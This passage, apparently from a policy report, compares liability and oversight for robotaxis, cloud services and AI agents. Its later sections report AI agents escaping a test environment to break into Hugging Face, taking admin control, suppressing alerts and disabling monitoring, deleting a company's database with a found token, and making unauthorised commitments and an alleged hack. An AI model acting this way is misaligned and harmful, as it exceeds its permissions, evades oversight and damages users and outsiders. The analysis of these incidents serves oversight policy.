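Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, after robotaxis had blocked emergency responders. Companies there now need a license and an emergency plan, and the state has more power to oversee their fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The risk of having a license suspended can be a stronger incentive than a fine. A company with $50 million in annual Texas revenue would lose about $4 million from a month's suspension, far more than from a few $10,000 penalties.

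In July 2026 the head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency responders. The letter described cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency" and asked companies to meet with the agency by the end of the month and bring solutions.

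The letter treats the problem mainly as one of software, whereas SB 1246 also covers what happens after the software fails. Only better software can prevent the first minutes of delay. But it will not remove the need for staff, because companies have the least experience with, and data on, rare events such as blackouts and earthquakes.

### Dividing duties and payment in Britain and Germany

British and German laws separate the duty to oversee a driverless car from the duty to compensate its victims. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorized company, often the manufacturer, responsible for how a self-driving car behaves. A person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is generally immune from prosecution for its driving, but must take over when the car gives a proper warning. If nobody in the car has that duty, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal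 with problems such as breakdowns. Regulators can fine these companies or suspend their permission to operate.

Under an earlier law from 2018, the car's insurer compensates people injured in a crash that an insured car causes while driving itself, so victims do not have to work out which of these parties was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Oversight will therefore depend partly on how often insurers bring these claims and whether they charge careful operators less. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so there are no results yet.

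Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off its driving system and approve maneuvers. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously but must respond when it signals a problem. If the supervisor approves a maneuver that would endanger people, the car must refuse it and bring itself to a safe stop. The law requires what the seven American companies promised Markey.

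The supervisor does not normally pay for a crash. The car's registered keeper, usually the company running the service, is strictly liable up to a statutory limit and must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. The keeper must also make sure the supervisor's duties are carried out.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the car | Who compensates crash victims first |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised car in the US | The driver | Usually the driver's insurer; the manufacturer if a court finds it at fault |
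| Driverless fleet in the US | The car's software and the company's remote staff | The company and its insurers |
| Driverless car in Britain | The licensed operator | The car's insurer |
| Driverless car in Germany | The technical supervisor | The registered keeper and its insurer |

The German keeper cannot escape liability by giving up control, as a lender could try to do under American environmental law. The keeper is legally required to have a supervisor and pays whether or not the supervisor acted, so the rule closely resembles liability by role. The supervisor, who can stop the car, is exposed mainly through their job and ordinary negligence claims.

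### Comparing fleets with supervised cars

Even if driverless fleets crashed much less often than supervised cars, the reason might not be their liability arrangements. Fleets mostly work in areas the company has mapped, with expensive sensors and professional maintenance. They need permits that a state can suspend, and every serious crash attracts national attention. A supervised car belongs to a customer who may take it almost anywhere and neglect its maintenance. Its driver is also prone to a kind of inattention that is not a risk in a driverless car.

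In Tempe and Key Largo, drivers with a great deal to lose did not watch the road, and the companies had ways to keep them attentive that the drivers themselves lacked. This suggests that a person's legal power to stop a machine is a poor guide to who can prevent a failure most cheaply. But these cases are better evidence of how oversight fails than of how often, because investigators and courts examine crashes, not the many occasions on which a driver took over in time. The cases therefore probably make human supervision look worse than it is.

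After July 2028, researchers could learn more about the effect of liability by comparing how quickly Waymo clears stalled cars in California and in states without a similar fine. They could also look for a cluster of cars cleared just before the 30-minute limit, which would be hard to explain by better software or easier streets. If clearance times improved across the whole range instead, the duty to send technicians might explain more of the improvement.

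SB 1246 requires companies to start reporting only when the fines begin, so their reports won't show what happened before the fines. Emergency dispatchers' records could show this if cities start noting now when a driverless car blocks a crew and when it moves. Those records would also be harder for a company to influence, which matters because companies have a reason to argue that a car was not really in the way.

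## Contracts, outages and breaches in cloud outsourcing

Under standard cloud contracts, customers bear nearly all the cost of outages that only the provider can end. If private bargaining can settle who bears losses anywhere, it should be able to do so here, because many of the losses fall on the provider's own customers, including banks and airlines with good lawyers. The people harmed when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, by contrast, have no contract with the company that runs it.

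### How provider and customer divide security

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and software that it runs in its own data centers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, describes security as a shared responsibility. AWS guards the buildings, maintains the hardware and keeps one customer's rented machines separate from another's. The customer sets up its firewalls, manages its passwords and decides which employees and programs can open which files.

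The customer agreement that AWS updated in June 2026 follows this division. AWS must take reasonable measures to help customers protect their data, while customers must configure the services properly and keep backups. Customers are also responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including what an intruder does, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement.

AWS chooses the default settings for a new machine, and the customer decides whether to change them. If an intruder exploits a weak default, the customer will usually bear the loss, even though AWS could have strengthened that setting for everyone.

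### What a customer gets back after an outage

The *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* covers EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. For customers that spread their machines across at least two locations, AWS aims to keep EC2 available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about four minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. After a longer outage, customers can claim a credit.

| Availability over the month | Downtime in a 30-day month | Credit, as a share of the month's EC2 bill in that region |
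|---|---|---|
| 99% to just under 99.99% | About 4 minutes to 7.2 hours | 10% |
| 95% to just under 99% | 7.2 to 36 hours | 30% |
| Under 95% | More than 36 hours | 100% |

Suppose an online store pays $200,000 a month for EC2 in one region, and a six-hour outage costs it $5 million in lost sales and overtime. EC2 was available for 99.2 percent of the month, so AWS credits the store 10 percent of its bill, or $20,000, and thus bears 0.4 percent of the loss.

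A much longer outage hardly changes this. If EC2 failed for two days and the store's losses grew in proportion, the store would lose $40 million and receive $200,000, so AWS's loss share would be 0.5 percent.

The store also has to claim the credit within about two months and supply logs that document the outage. AWS normally applies credits only to future EC2 bills, so a customer that leaves over the outage may get nothing.

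The store could not sue for the rest, because the credit is its only remedy for an outage. The customer agreement also rules out claims for lost profits, lost customers and indirect losses. For other claims, AWS owes no more than the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The store's cap would be $2.4 million, but the exclusions would still bar a claim for lost sales.

These limits do not bind third parties. But if a third party sues AWS over a customer's use of its services, the customer must generally indemnify AWS for its losses, and the liability cap does not apply. The customer may therefore end up paying for a loss that the lawsuit seemed to move to AWS.

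Microsoft and Google publish broadly similar terms. Large customers can often negotiate better terms but usually keep them confidential, so the standard terms may understate what these customers could recover.

### When a provider may switch off a customer

AWS may suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's activity threatens AWS, other customers or third parties, or may be fraudulent. It may also do so if the customer stops paying or breaks the agreement. The terms do not list danger to the customer alone as a ground for suspension. Under them, the host in the garden-shop case could not clearly justify stopping the purchasing agent just to save the retailer money.

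Unlike the garden-shop host, which owed a credit for a mistaken shutdown, AWS owes no credits for a suspension its agreement allows, and it may still bill for fees the customer incurs during the suspension. AWS also owes nothing for failing to notice a customer's runaway program, so its contract gives it little financial reason to prefer either mistake. Its decisions probably depend more on the danger to its own systems and on how customers would react.

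### Capital One and Amazon's metadata service

In July 2019, the bank Capital One announced that a hacker had stolen the personal information of about 98 million Americans from its storage on AWS. The hacker, a former Amazon employee named Paige Thompson, had found a firewall the bank had misconfigured. She tricked it into relaying her requests to AWS's metadata service, an attack called server-side request forgery. That service gives temporary passwords to programs running on a customer's machine, and the passwords she obtained had wide enough permissions to open the bank's files.

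Either company could have prevented the theft. Capital One could have fixed the firewall or limited the permissions, and AWS could have made the metadata service reject relayed requests. Two senators argued in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, that Amazon knew or should have known about the weakness, and that its competitors had dealt with it years earlier. According to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services*, AWS's security chief had already told Wyden that this kind of request forgery "was not the primary factor" and blamed the bank's configuration error.

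Capital One paid an $80 million fine to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud (OCC, 2020). The bank's own auditors had missed "numerous weaknesses," according to Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes the fine as the regulator's first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach.

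The victims sued both companies. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) approved a fund of $190 million, or about $1.94 per person before legal fees, although people with documented losses could claim up to $25,000. MLex's *Capital One, plaintiffs suing over 2019 data breach reach $190 million settlement* (2022) reports that Capital One had to pay the money. The settlement also released AWS from the victims' negligence claims, according to Edwards (2021). AWS is not known to have paid any of the $270 million in fines and settlement money.

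AWS still changed its product, releasing a second version of the metadata service in November 2019. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that a program must now begin with an unusual type of request that most misconfigured firewalls do not pass on. The service replies with a secret token, which the program must include whenever it requests a password. By default, the reply containing the token cannot travel beyond the customer's machine. CIO Dive reported that AWS also planned to scan the internet for customers' firewall problems.

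However, AWS left the old version on by default because some customers' software depended on it. Datadog Security Labs found that customers were slow to switch. AWS did not announce until 2023 that new types of machine would support only the safer version unless the customer turned the old one back on, according to InfoQ (2023).

The four-month response suggests that publicity and political pressure can get a provider to act even when it pays none of the damages. The four-year delay in changing the default is harder to interpret. AWS might have changed it sooner if it had shared the cost of its customers' breaches, but a sudden switch would have broken some customers' programs.

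### Stolen passwords at Snowflake's customers

In 2024 thieves took data from customers of Snowflake, a cloud database company. They logged in with passwords, some of them years old, that malicious software had collected from the computers of the customers' employees and contractors. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated, counted about 165 organizations that might have been exposed. AT&T, Ticketmaster and the bank Santander were among the victims. The stolen passwords worked because the accounts did not use multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

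Customers could have changed their passwords and told their staff to turn on multi-factor login. But Snowflake had left enrollment largely to individual users, and it did not give customers' administrators a simple way to require multi-factor login until July 2024, after the thefts. Snowflake later made it the default for people using new accounts and began phasing out logins that used only a password.

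People whose data had been stolen sued Snowflake and several of its customers, and the cases were combined in Montana. The US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* records that one customer, the retailer Neiman Marcus, reached its own settlement. A customer can therefore end up paying people harmed by a breach that its provider could have made much harder.

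A stricter security default can be worth its cost even when every customer finds it a nuisance. Suppose that requiring multi-factor login costs each of 10,000 customers $2,000 in staff time, or $20 million, and prevents $100 million in losses. A provider that bears 1 percent of those losses would save $1 million. It would not require multi-factor login if it expected to lose more than that from annoyed customers leaving.

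### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs on customers' computers and receives updates over the internet. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not restart the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

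CrowdStrike could have prevented the outage by testing the update properly or sending it to a few computers first. Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program but not this type of update, though they could prepare to recover quickly. Stempel (2025) reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* that Delta Air Lines canceled 7,000 flights, while other airlines' disruptions eased faster.

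Delta puts its losses at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer has said the company's liability should be below $10 million, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike and Delta Fight Over Who's to Blame*. CrowdStrike would then bear under 2 percent of Delta's loss. CrowdStrike relies partly on a liability cap in its contract, NBC Philadelphia reported.

Delta Air Lines (2024) sued on seven grounds, from computer trespass to strict liability for a defective product. The most important may be gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, because courts often refuse to apply liability caps to it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let that claim proceed, citing Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. She also allowed the trespass claim and a narrower fraud claim. The US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York also let negligence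 and gross negligence claims proceed against the internet services company Cloudflare.

These rulings mean only that the claims are strong enough to continue if the allegations are true. The parties in Delta's case were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike (2026) reported on the quarter ended April 30, 2026. A large award would weaken liability caps for badly careless providers, but it would help customers less if their provider made an ordinary mistake.

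Delta's passengers also sued CrowdStrike and lost. As CrowdStrike noted at the time, the trial court ruled that federal law bars state-law claims related to airline services, even against companies that are not airlines. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. The US government investigated Delta, CrowdStrike's customer, over the disruption and later closed its inquiry, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

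Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer argues it owes the airline nothing because third parties have already compensated United in full. If that is true, United has recovered the kind of loss that Delta is still trying to recover in court.

CrowdStrike has still borne some costs from the incident. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* lists $60 million and $118 million in two financial years, after insurance, and the company recorded another $18 million in the following quarter. These figures include legal and professional fees, so they do not measure what customers received. By comparison, Gizmodo cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and expects insurance to cover them completely, so the settlements will affect its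 incentives less unless its premiums rise.

After the outage, CrowdStrike expanded its testing, began releasing this type of update in stages and let customers choose when to receive it. Choosing the timing gives customers some ability to halt an update, but those that wait are exposed for longer to attacks the update would have stopped.

### Amazon's October 2025 outage

Late on October 19, 2025, a fault in AWS's automated systems in Northern Virginia deleted the internet address of one of its main database services. Programs could no longer find the database, and failures spread to well-known apps, banks and government websites. AWS restored the address in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines until the following afternoon.

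Only AWS could repair the fault. Customers could have kept a spare copy of their systems in another region, but that can be expensive, and some services elsewhere also depended on Northern Virginia. Afterward, AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could add safeguards.

What AWS owed depended on more than how long the disruption lasted. Under the EC2 agreement, a region counts as unavailable only when all of a customer's running machines there lose their outside connections. AWS reported that machines already running kept working normally. A store that could not start extra machines to handle its morning customers might therefore have had no claim for an EC2 credit, even if it lost more than half a day's sales.

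### A contract for when both sides can slack

Delta and CrowdStrike could each have reduced the harm from the outage, and Capital One and AWS could each have done the same before the breach. *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, by Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, models this problem for firms that hire a managed security provider, which protects many clients' systems. In the model, neither side can see how much effort the other makes.

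The usual contract refunds the client some money after a breach. As in the earlier two-party model, no division of the loss makes both sides choose the right effort. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan find that adding an extra loss or a payment to an outsider after each breach does not solve the problem either. This is probably because the extra cost also raises the effort that would be best for the two parties together.

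They find that a contract among the provider and at least two clients can solve this problem. In a simplified example with two clients, a breach would cost either one $1 million. If one client suffers a breach, it bears its own loss and the provider pays $1 million to the other client. The provider and the affected client each lose $1 million, so both have a full incentive to prevent the breach. Because the payment goes to the other client, no money leaves the group, and the provider can raise its fees to cover the payments it expects to make.

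The payments become more complicated when one client's precautions also protect another, for example because their networks are connected. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan show that a suitable contract still exists and that its payments remain easy to calculate as the number of clients grows.

Such a contract would be hard to run. B would profit from A's misfortune, and A and the provider could together save $1 million by hiding the breach from B. All three would also need a reliable way to establish that a breach had happened. By contrast, a victim who is owed an ordinary refund wants to report the failure.

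### Why providers spend on reliability anyway

AWS, Snowflake and CrowdStrike all made significant changes after these failures, although their contracts gave them little financial reason to. This is partly because of scale. A provider can often protect all of its customers with a single precaution, so bearing even a tiny share of each customer's loss can make that precaution worthwhile.

In the earlier one-party model, a provider with a 0.4 percent loss share spends nothing to protect one customer with an expected loss of 100. If the same spending protects 10,000 such customers, their combined expected loss is 1 million, and the provider spends about 62, which cuts that loss by 98 percent, to about 15,800. For the provider and customers combined, it would be better to spend 999, which would cut the loss to 1,000. Scale can therefore make a service much more reliable than you would expect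 from its contract, even though the provider still spends far too little on prevention.

Fear of losing customers adds to this incentive. CrowdStrike's share price fell by about a third in the weeks after its outage, which gave its managers and owners a strong reason to prevent another. Most of its customers have stayed, however. Revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2026 was $1.39 billion, up 26 percent from a year earlier.

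CrowdStrike may have achieved this growth by improving its software enough to keep its customers, which would mean that the threat of losing its reputation worked. Or replacing security software on thousands of computers may be so troublesome that customers stay even after a disaster, in which case that threat is weak. Some customers who wanted to leave may not have had the chance, because most of CrowdStrike's contracts last one to three years and do not allow them to cancel freely.

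Reputation probably prevents outages better than breaches like Capital One's. When AWS fails, thousands of customers notice within minutes and know whom to blame. A weak default setting may go unnoticed for years, and when a thief exploits it, the provider can point to the customer's mistake. Reputation also protects outsiders less. People who applied for a Capital One credit card had not chosen AWS, and most probably did not know that the bank used it.

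These cases do not show whether outsourcing makes failures more or less common, because each became well known through its failure. Comparing breach rates between firms that use the cloud and firms that do not would also be misleading, because the two groups may differ in size, age and technical skill, and a firm that monitors its systems badly may never discover its breaches. Provider-wide changes offer a better test. For example, researchers could compare account takeovers before and after Snowflake required multi-factor login, using older accounts that had not yet switched as a comparison group.

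Even if a cloud provider fails less often than its customers' own computers, outsourcing may not be safer overall. Suppose 1,000 banks run their own computers, and each has one day of downtime a year, with the dates spread across the year. If they all move to one provider that fails for a day every two years, each bank's average downtime is halved. But all 1,000 banks now fail on the same day, so their customers can't turn to another bank.

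### Supervising the provider directly

Financial regulators in Europe have responded to this danger by supervising providers directly rather than making them pay for more of the losses. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. That November, EU authorities named 19 technology companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical to the financial sector.

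One of three EU financial authorities leads the oversight of each company. It can demand information, inspect the company's premises and recommend changes. The company then has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't.

A company that obstructs this process can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. For a company with revenue of $100 billion a year, that is about $2.7 million a day, or almost $500 million in total. The penalty applies to withholding information, reports or access, not to an outage or to rejecting a recommendation. If a company ignores a serious risk, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or stop using its service.

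Direct oversight has some advantages over liability. Inspectors can ask about a weak default setting before anyone exploits it, and they can consider harm to bank customers who would struggle to win a lawsuit. They don't need to work out how much of Delta's loss came from a bad update and how much from a slow recovery. But they need enough expertise to recognize a weakness that the provider's engineers may have missed, and their recommendations don't compensate anyone.

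The last-resort power is also difficult to use. A bank may need months or years to move its systems to another provider, so an order to stop using the current one quickly could cause the disruption that regulators want to prevent. A provider that knows this has less reason to fear the order. DORA still preserves some of the bank's incentive to be careful, because banks remain fully responsible for their compliance when they outsource.

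The United Kingdom has a similar regime, based on a 2023 law, in which the Treasury designates certain providers as critical third parties. The Bank of England and two other regulators can then require those providers to test their systems and report serious incidents, and can restrict the services they offer to financial firms. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later a parliamentary committee criticized the Treasury for not having designated any providers. Until the Treasury designates a provider, regulators cannot use these powers over it and must rely mainly on the banks that use it, much as the American regulator did with Capital One.

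## Contracts, insurance and incidents of AI agents

Cloud customers bear most of the cost when a provider's service fails. Customers of AI developers accept similar limits on what they can recover, and usually also accept responsibility for whatever the agent does. These terms can leave losses with the customer even when the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer can switch it off. The developer cannot switch off a model that the customer has downloaded.

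### Who can halt each kind of agent

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers. The deployer sends it requests over the internet and uses its own software to act on the answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a deployer can run it on its own computers. A personal agent acts through an individual's accounts, such as email or a payment card, and its developer often runs both the model and the software that carries out its instructions. Details vary by product, but the usual division is as follows.

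| | Hosted model | Open-weight model run by the deployer | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs | The developer has the requests and answers; the deployer has the actions | The deployer | The developer; the user may see a history |
| Who can revoke access | The deployer can cancel the agent's passwords; the developer can suspend the deployer's account | The deployer | The user, the developer, and the bank or website the agent is using |
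| Who can stop it midway | The deployer can stop its software; the developer can stop further answers | The deployer, or a host that shuts down the servers | The user, if watching; the developer at any time |

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyze the attack with hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, where no model provider could interrupt the work or see the data.

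A careless deployer would have the same freedom. If the model's developer had to pay for that deployer's losses, this could affect which models the developer releases, but not how quickly anyone halts them.

The user of a personal agent often has the authority to stop it but isn't watching. *Acting with AI* recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A spending limit on his card might not have helped, because the agent made a promise rather than a payment. The developer could have made the agent ask him before committing him to anything large.

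### What developers disclose about stopping controls

Deployers have little information for comparing the safety of agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes 30 leading agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. Only four had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Most buyers therefore lack the knowledge of a product's safety that Shavell's model assumes.

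MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The switch then blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs.

A false alarm costs less when the halt can be limited to something small, such as one session. In the earlier example of a $1 million failure, a $20,000 halt was worthwhile once the chance of failure passed 2 percent. If halting one session cost $500, it would be worthwhile once the chance passed 0.05 percent.

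OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Automated monitors now examine agents' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

A rule like this depends on the monitors noticing the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time. The evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

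Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A firm can therefore lose its ability to halt an agent without having sold or signed away that ability.

### What customers agree to

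OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for the actions of their personal agents, called "dots," including purchases. Customers must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences," which includes setting limits and reviewing the agents' actions. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) likewise make users responsible for every action its model, Claude, takes for them.

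The table below also draws on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and, for individuals, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). The cap for OpenAI's business customers comes from ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary, so it is less certain than the other caps.

| Agreement | Most the developer owes the customer | Who covers claims by third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees for the previous 12 months | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims about its inputs or prohibited uses |
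| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The user covers claims arising from use of the service |
| OpenAI, business | Payments for the previous 12 months | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims |
| OpenAI, consumer | 12 months' payments for the service or $100, whichever is greater | A user covers claims only if it is a business |

A consumer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Either amount would be a small fraction of what Heyneman spent in Davos.

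Business customers have higher caps, but may recover nothing for some kinds of loss. Anthropic's terms rule out claims for lost profits, revenue and data, even if Anthropic was negligent. If a faulty agent cost a retailer $30,000 in sales, the retailer could not recover that money even if it had paid Anthropic $40,000 in fees that year.

Anthropic's liability cap does not apply to its indemnity for intellectual property claims, such as a lawsuit alleging that Claude copied someone's work. The indemnity excludes claims that arise from combining Claude with other companies' technology. Anthropic makes no similar promise to cover losses when an agent deletes a database or orders too much stock.

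OpenAI indemnifies business customers against intellectual property claims, but not if they disabled, ignored or failed to use its relevant safety features. A developer could offer similar terms for agents, paying part of a loss if the customer had kept spending limits and alerts switched on. Both would then have a reason to take care, as under the weak form of the proposal.

Indemnities can also make the user pay for an outsider's loss. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If that person sued the developer, terms like Anthropic's could require the user to reimburse the developer, even though he had not asked for a hack. Courts in some places may refuse to enforce such a clause against a consumer.

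Developers keep broad rights to cut customers off. Anthropic may suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes there is a risk to its services or that the customer has broken its rules, and it is not liable for the consequences. OpenAI may suspend an individual whose use could harm OpenAI, its users or anyone else, so it could stop an agent that was harming only the person using it. These rights do not oblige either company to watch for such harm. Like a cloud provider's contract, the terms allow a developer to intervene but give it little financial reason to do so well.

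The cloud host Vercel has also revised its terms to clarify who is responsible when AI acts on a customer's account, according to its *Updates to legal terms*.

As with cloud services, large customers may privately negotiate better terms, perhaps including a deadline for the developer to respond to a request to stop an agent. Published terms don't show how many customers get such rights or what they pay for them.

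### How insurance can strengthen or weaken oversight

A deployer left with most of the loss may try to pass it to an insurer. But since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, which cover a business for harm to other people. Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry, wrote the exclusions, and each insurer decides whether to use them.

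An insurance exclusion gives a deployer more reason to monitor its agents, because the deployer must pay for any excluded harm itself. But if the deployer is judgment-proof, the exclusion mainly removes money that would have compensated victims.

Other companies have begun to sell cover for AI failures. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 for losses caused by AI systems that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched the same year, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own standard. An audit lets an insurer check logs and stopping procedures before it sets a price. But both products are new, so insurers have had little time to learn which controls reduce claims.

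Suppose a deployer faces a 5 percent chance each year of a $2 million failure. Monitoring would cost $30,000 a year and reduce that chance to 1 percent, cutting the expected loss from $100,000 to $20,000. The table leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit. Where the premium is the same for everyone, the insurer is assumed to expect no monitoring.

| Insurance | Deployer's expected cost without monitoring | With monitoring | Does it monitor? |
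|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, same premium for everyone | $100,000 | $130,000 | No |
| Full cover, lower premium for monitoring | $100,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Cover for 80% of the loss, same premium for everyone | $100,000 | $114,000 | No |
| Cover for 50% of the loss, same premium for everyone | $100,000 | $90,000 | Yes |

The effect of full cover depends on whether the insurer can observe the deployer's care, as with compulsory insurance in Shavell's analysis. An insurer that cannot observe care can leave part of the loss with the deployer. In this example, the deployer must bear more than 37.5 percent of the loss before monitoring is worthwhile.

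An insurer could instead refuse to pay if the deployer had switched off monitoring. That would give deployers a strong incentive to keep it on, but could leave victims without compensation when a deployer switched it off anyway.

Insurance is less useful for a party whose contract already protects it. The garden-shop contractor owes its client at most $27,000, so an insurer covering that debt would gain little from inspecting the contractor's night staff. The retailer's insurer has much more at stake. It could require the retailer, as a condition of its policy, to give the contractor a pause button, so that the people who see the alerts would have the authority to pause the agent.

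After paying the retailer, the insurer could try to recover the money from the contractor or the developer. But it would normally take over only the retailer's own rights, so the same liability caps would limit what it could recover.

### The deletion of PocketOS's data

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent came from the coding-tool company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS stored its data with the cloud host Railway. The founder of PocketOS gave his account about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

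The agent was working on a test system when it ran into a login problem, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it used an access token, which works like a password, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's tokens also allowed their holders to delete data. Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation, which also destroyed the backups that Railway kept there.

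No person could realistically have noticed the mistake and intervened in nine seconds. Anthropic could have cut off the model and PocketOS could have closed the program, but a single request had already done the damage. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would have been far too slow as well. The useful precautions had to be in place beforehand:

- Railway could have limited what each token allowed, delayed permanent deletion or stored backups separately.
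- Cursor could have blocked destructive commands more reliably. Crane says that its documentation advertised guardrails against them.
- PocketOS could have kept a recent backup elsewhere. Crane says that the company did not know the token could delete data.

PocketOS and its customers bore the immediate losses. The company restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. People arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their reservations. Railway later patched its safeguards and helped recover data, according to the AI Incident Database, so the permanent loss was probably smaller than Crane first feared.

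Crane had contacted lawyers and had reason to emphasize the vendors' mistakes, and he wrote too early to know whether any of them would pay. Still, his account shows a difficulty with the proposal. A court looking for the party that could halt the agent might choose PocketOS or Cursor, although neither could have halted it in time. If the court looked for the cheapest cost avoider instead, it might choose Railway, because one delay before permanent deletion would protect all of Railway's customers.

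### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI held nearly all the means of halting the agents. It built and ran the models, controlled the test environment and employed the people who responded to alerts. It was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. The agents escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

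OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs |
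| July 7 | Repairs were in place | It resumed the tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | It did not yet know |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led to evidence that its agents were involved | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| July 25 | The investigation continued | It stopped all training and use of the main research model involved |

Hugging Face had detected the agents and stopped them on its own systems by the time OpenAI made contact, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement.

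OpenAI had the access, the authority and some of the relevant information to stop the test in June. Its staff correctly traced the alert to the agents but misjudged the danger. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages to one another were. Bearing a larger share of the losses would not automatically have corrected either mistake, but it might have led OpenAI to spend more on monitoring and on training its staff to respond.

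The June decision also fits the earlier model of an overseer that bears the whole loss from stopping but little of the loss from failure. Stopping the test would have delayed OpenAI's research, while a break-in would mostly harm someone else. But the staff may simply have believed the agents could not get out. OpenAI also had reason to care about the risk, because the agents had attacked its own systems too.

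OpenAI's new procedure might have changed the outcome. The June alert was not a false alarm, so staff following the 30-minute rule should have paused the test. But that rule covers alerts from the new monitors, and the June alert came from a separate security tool.

### Who paid for the Hugging Face intrusion

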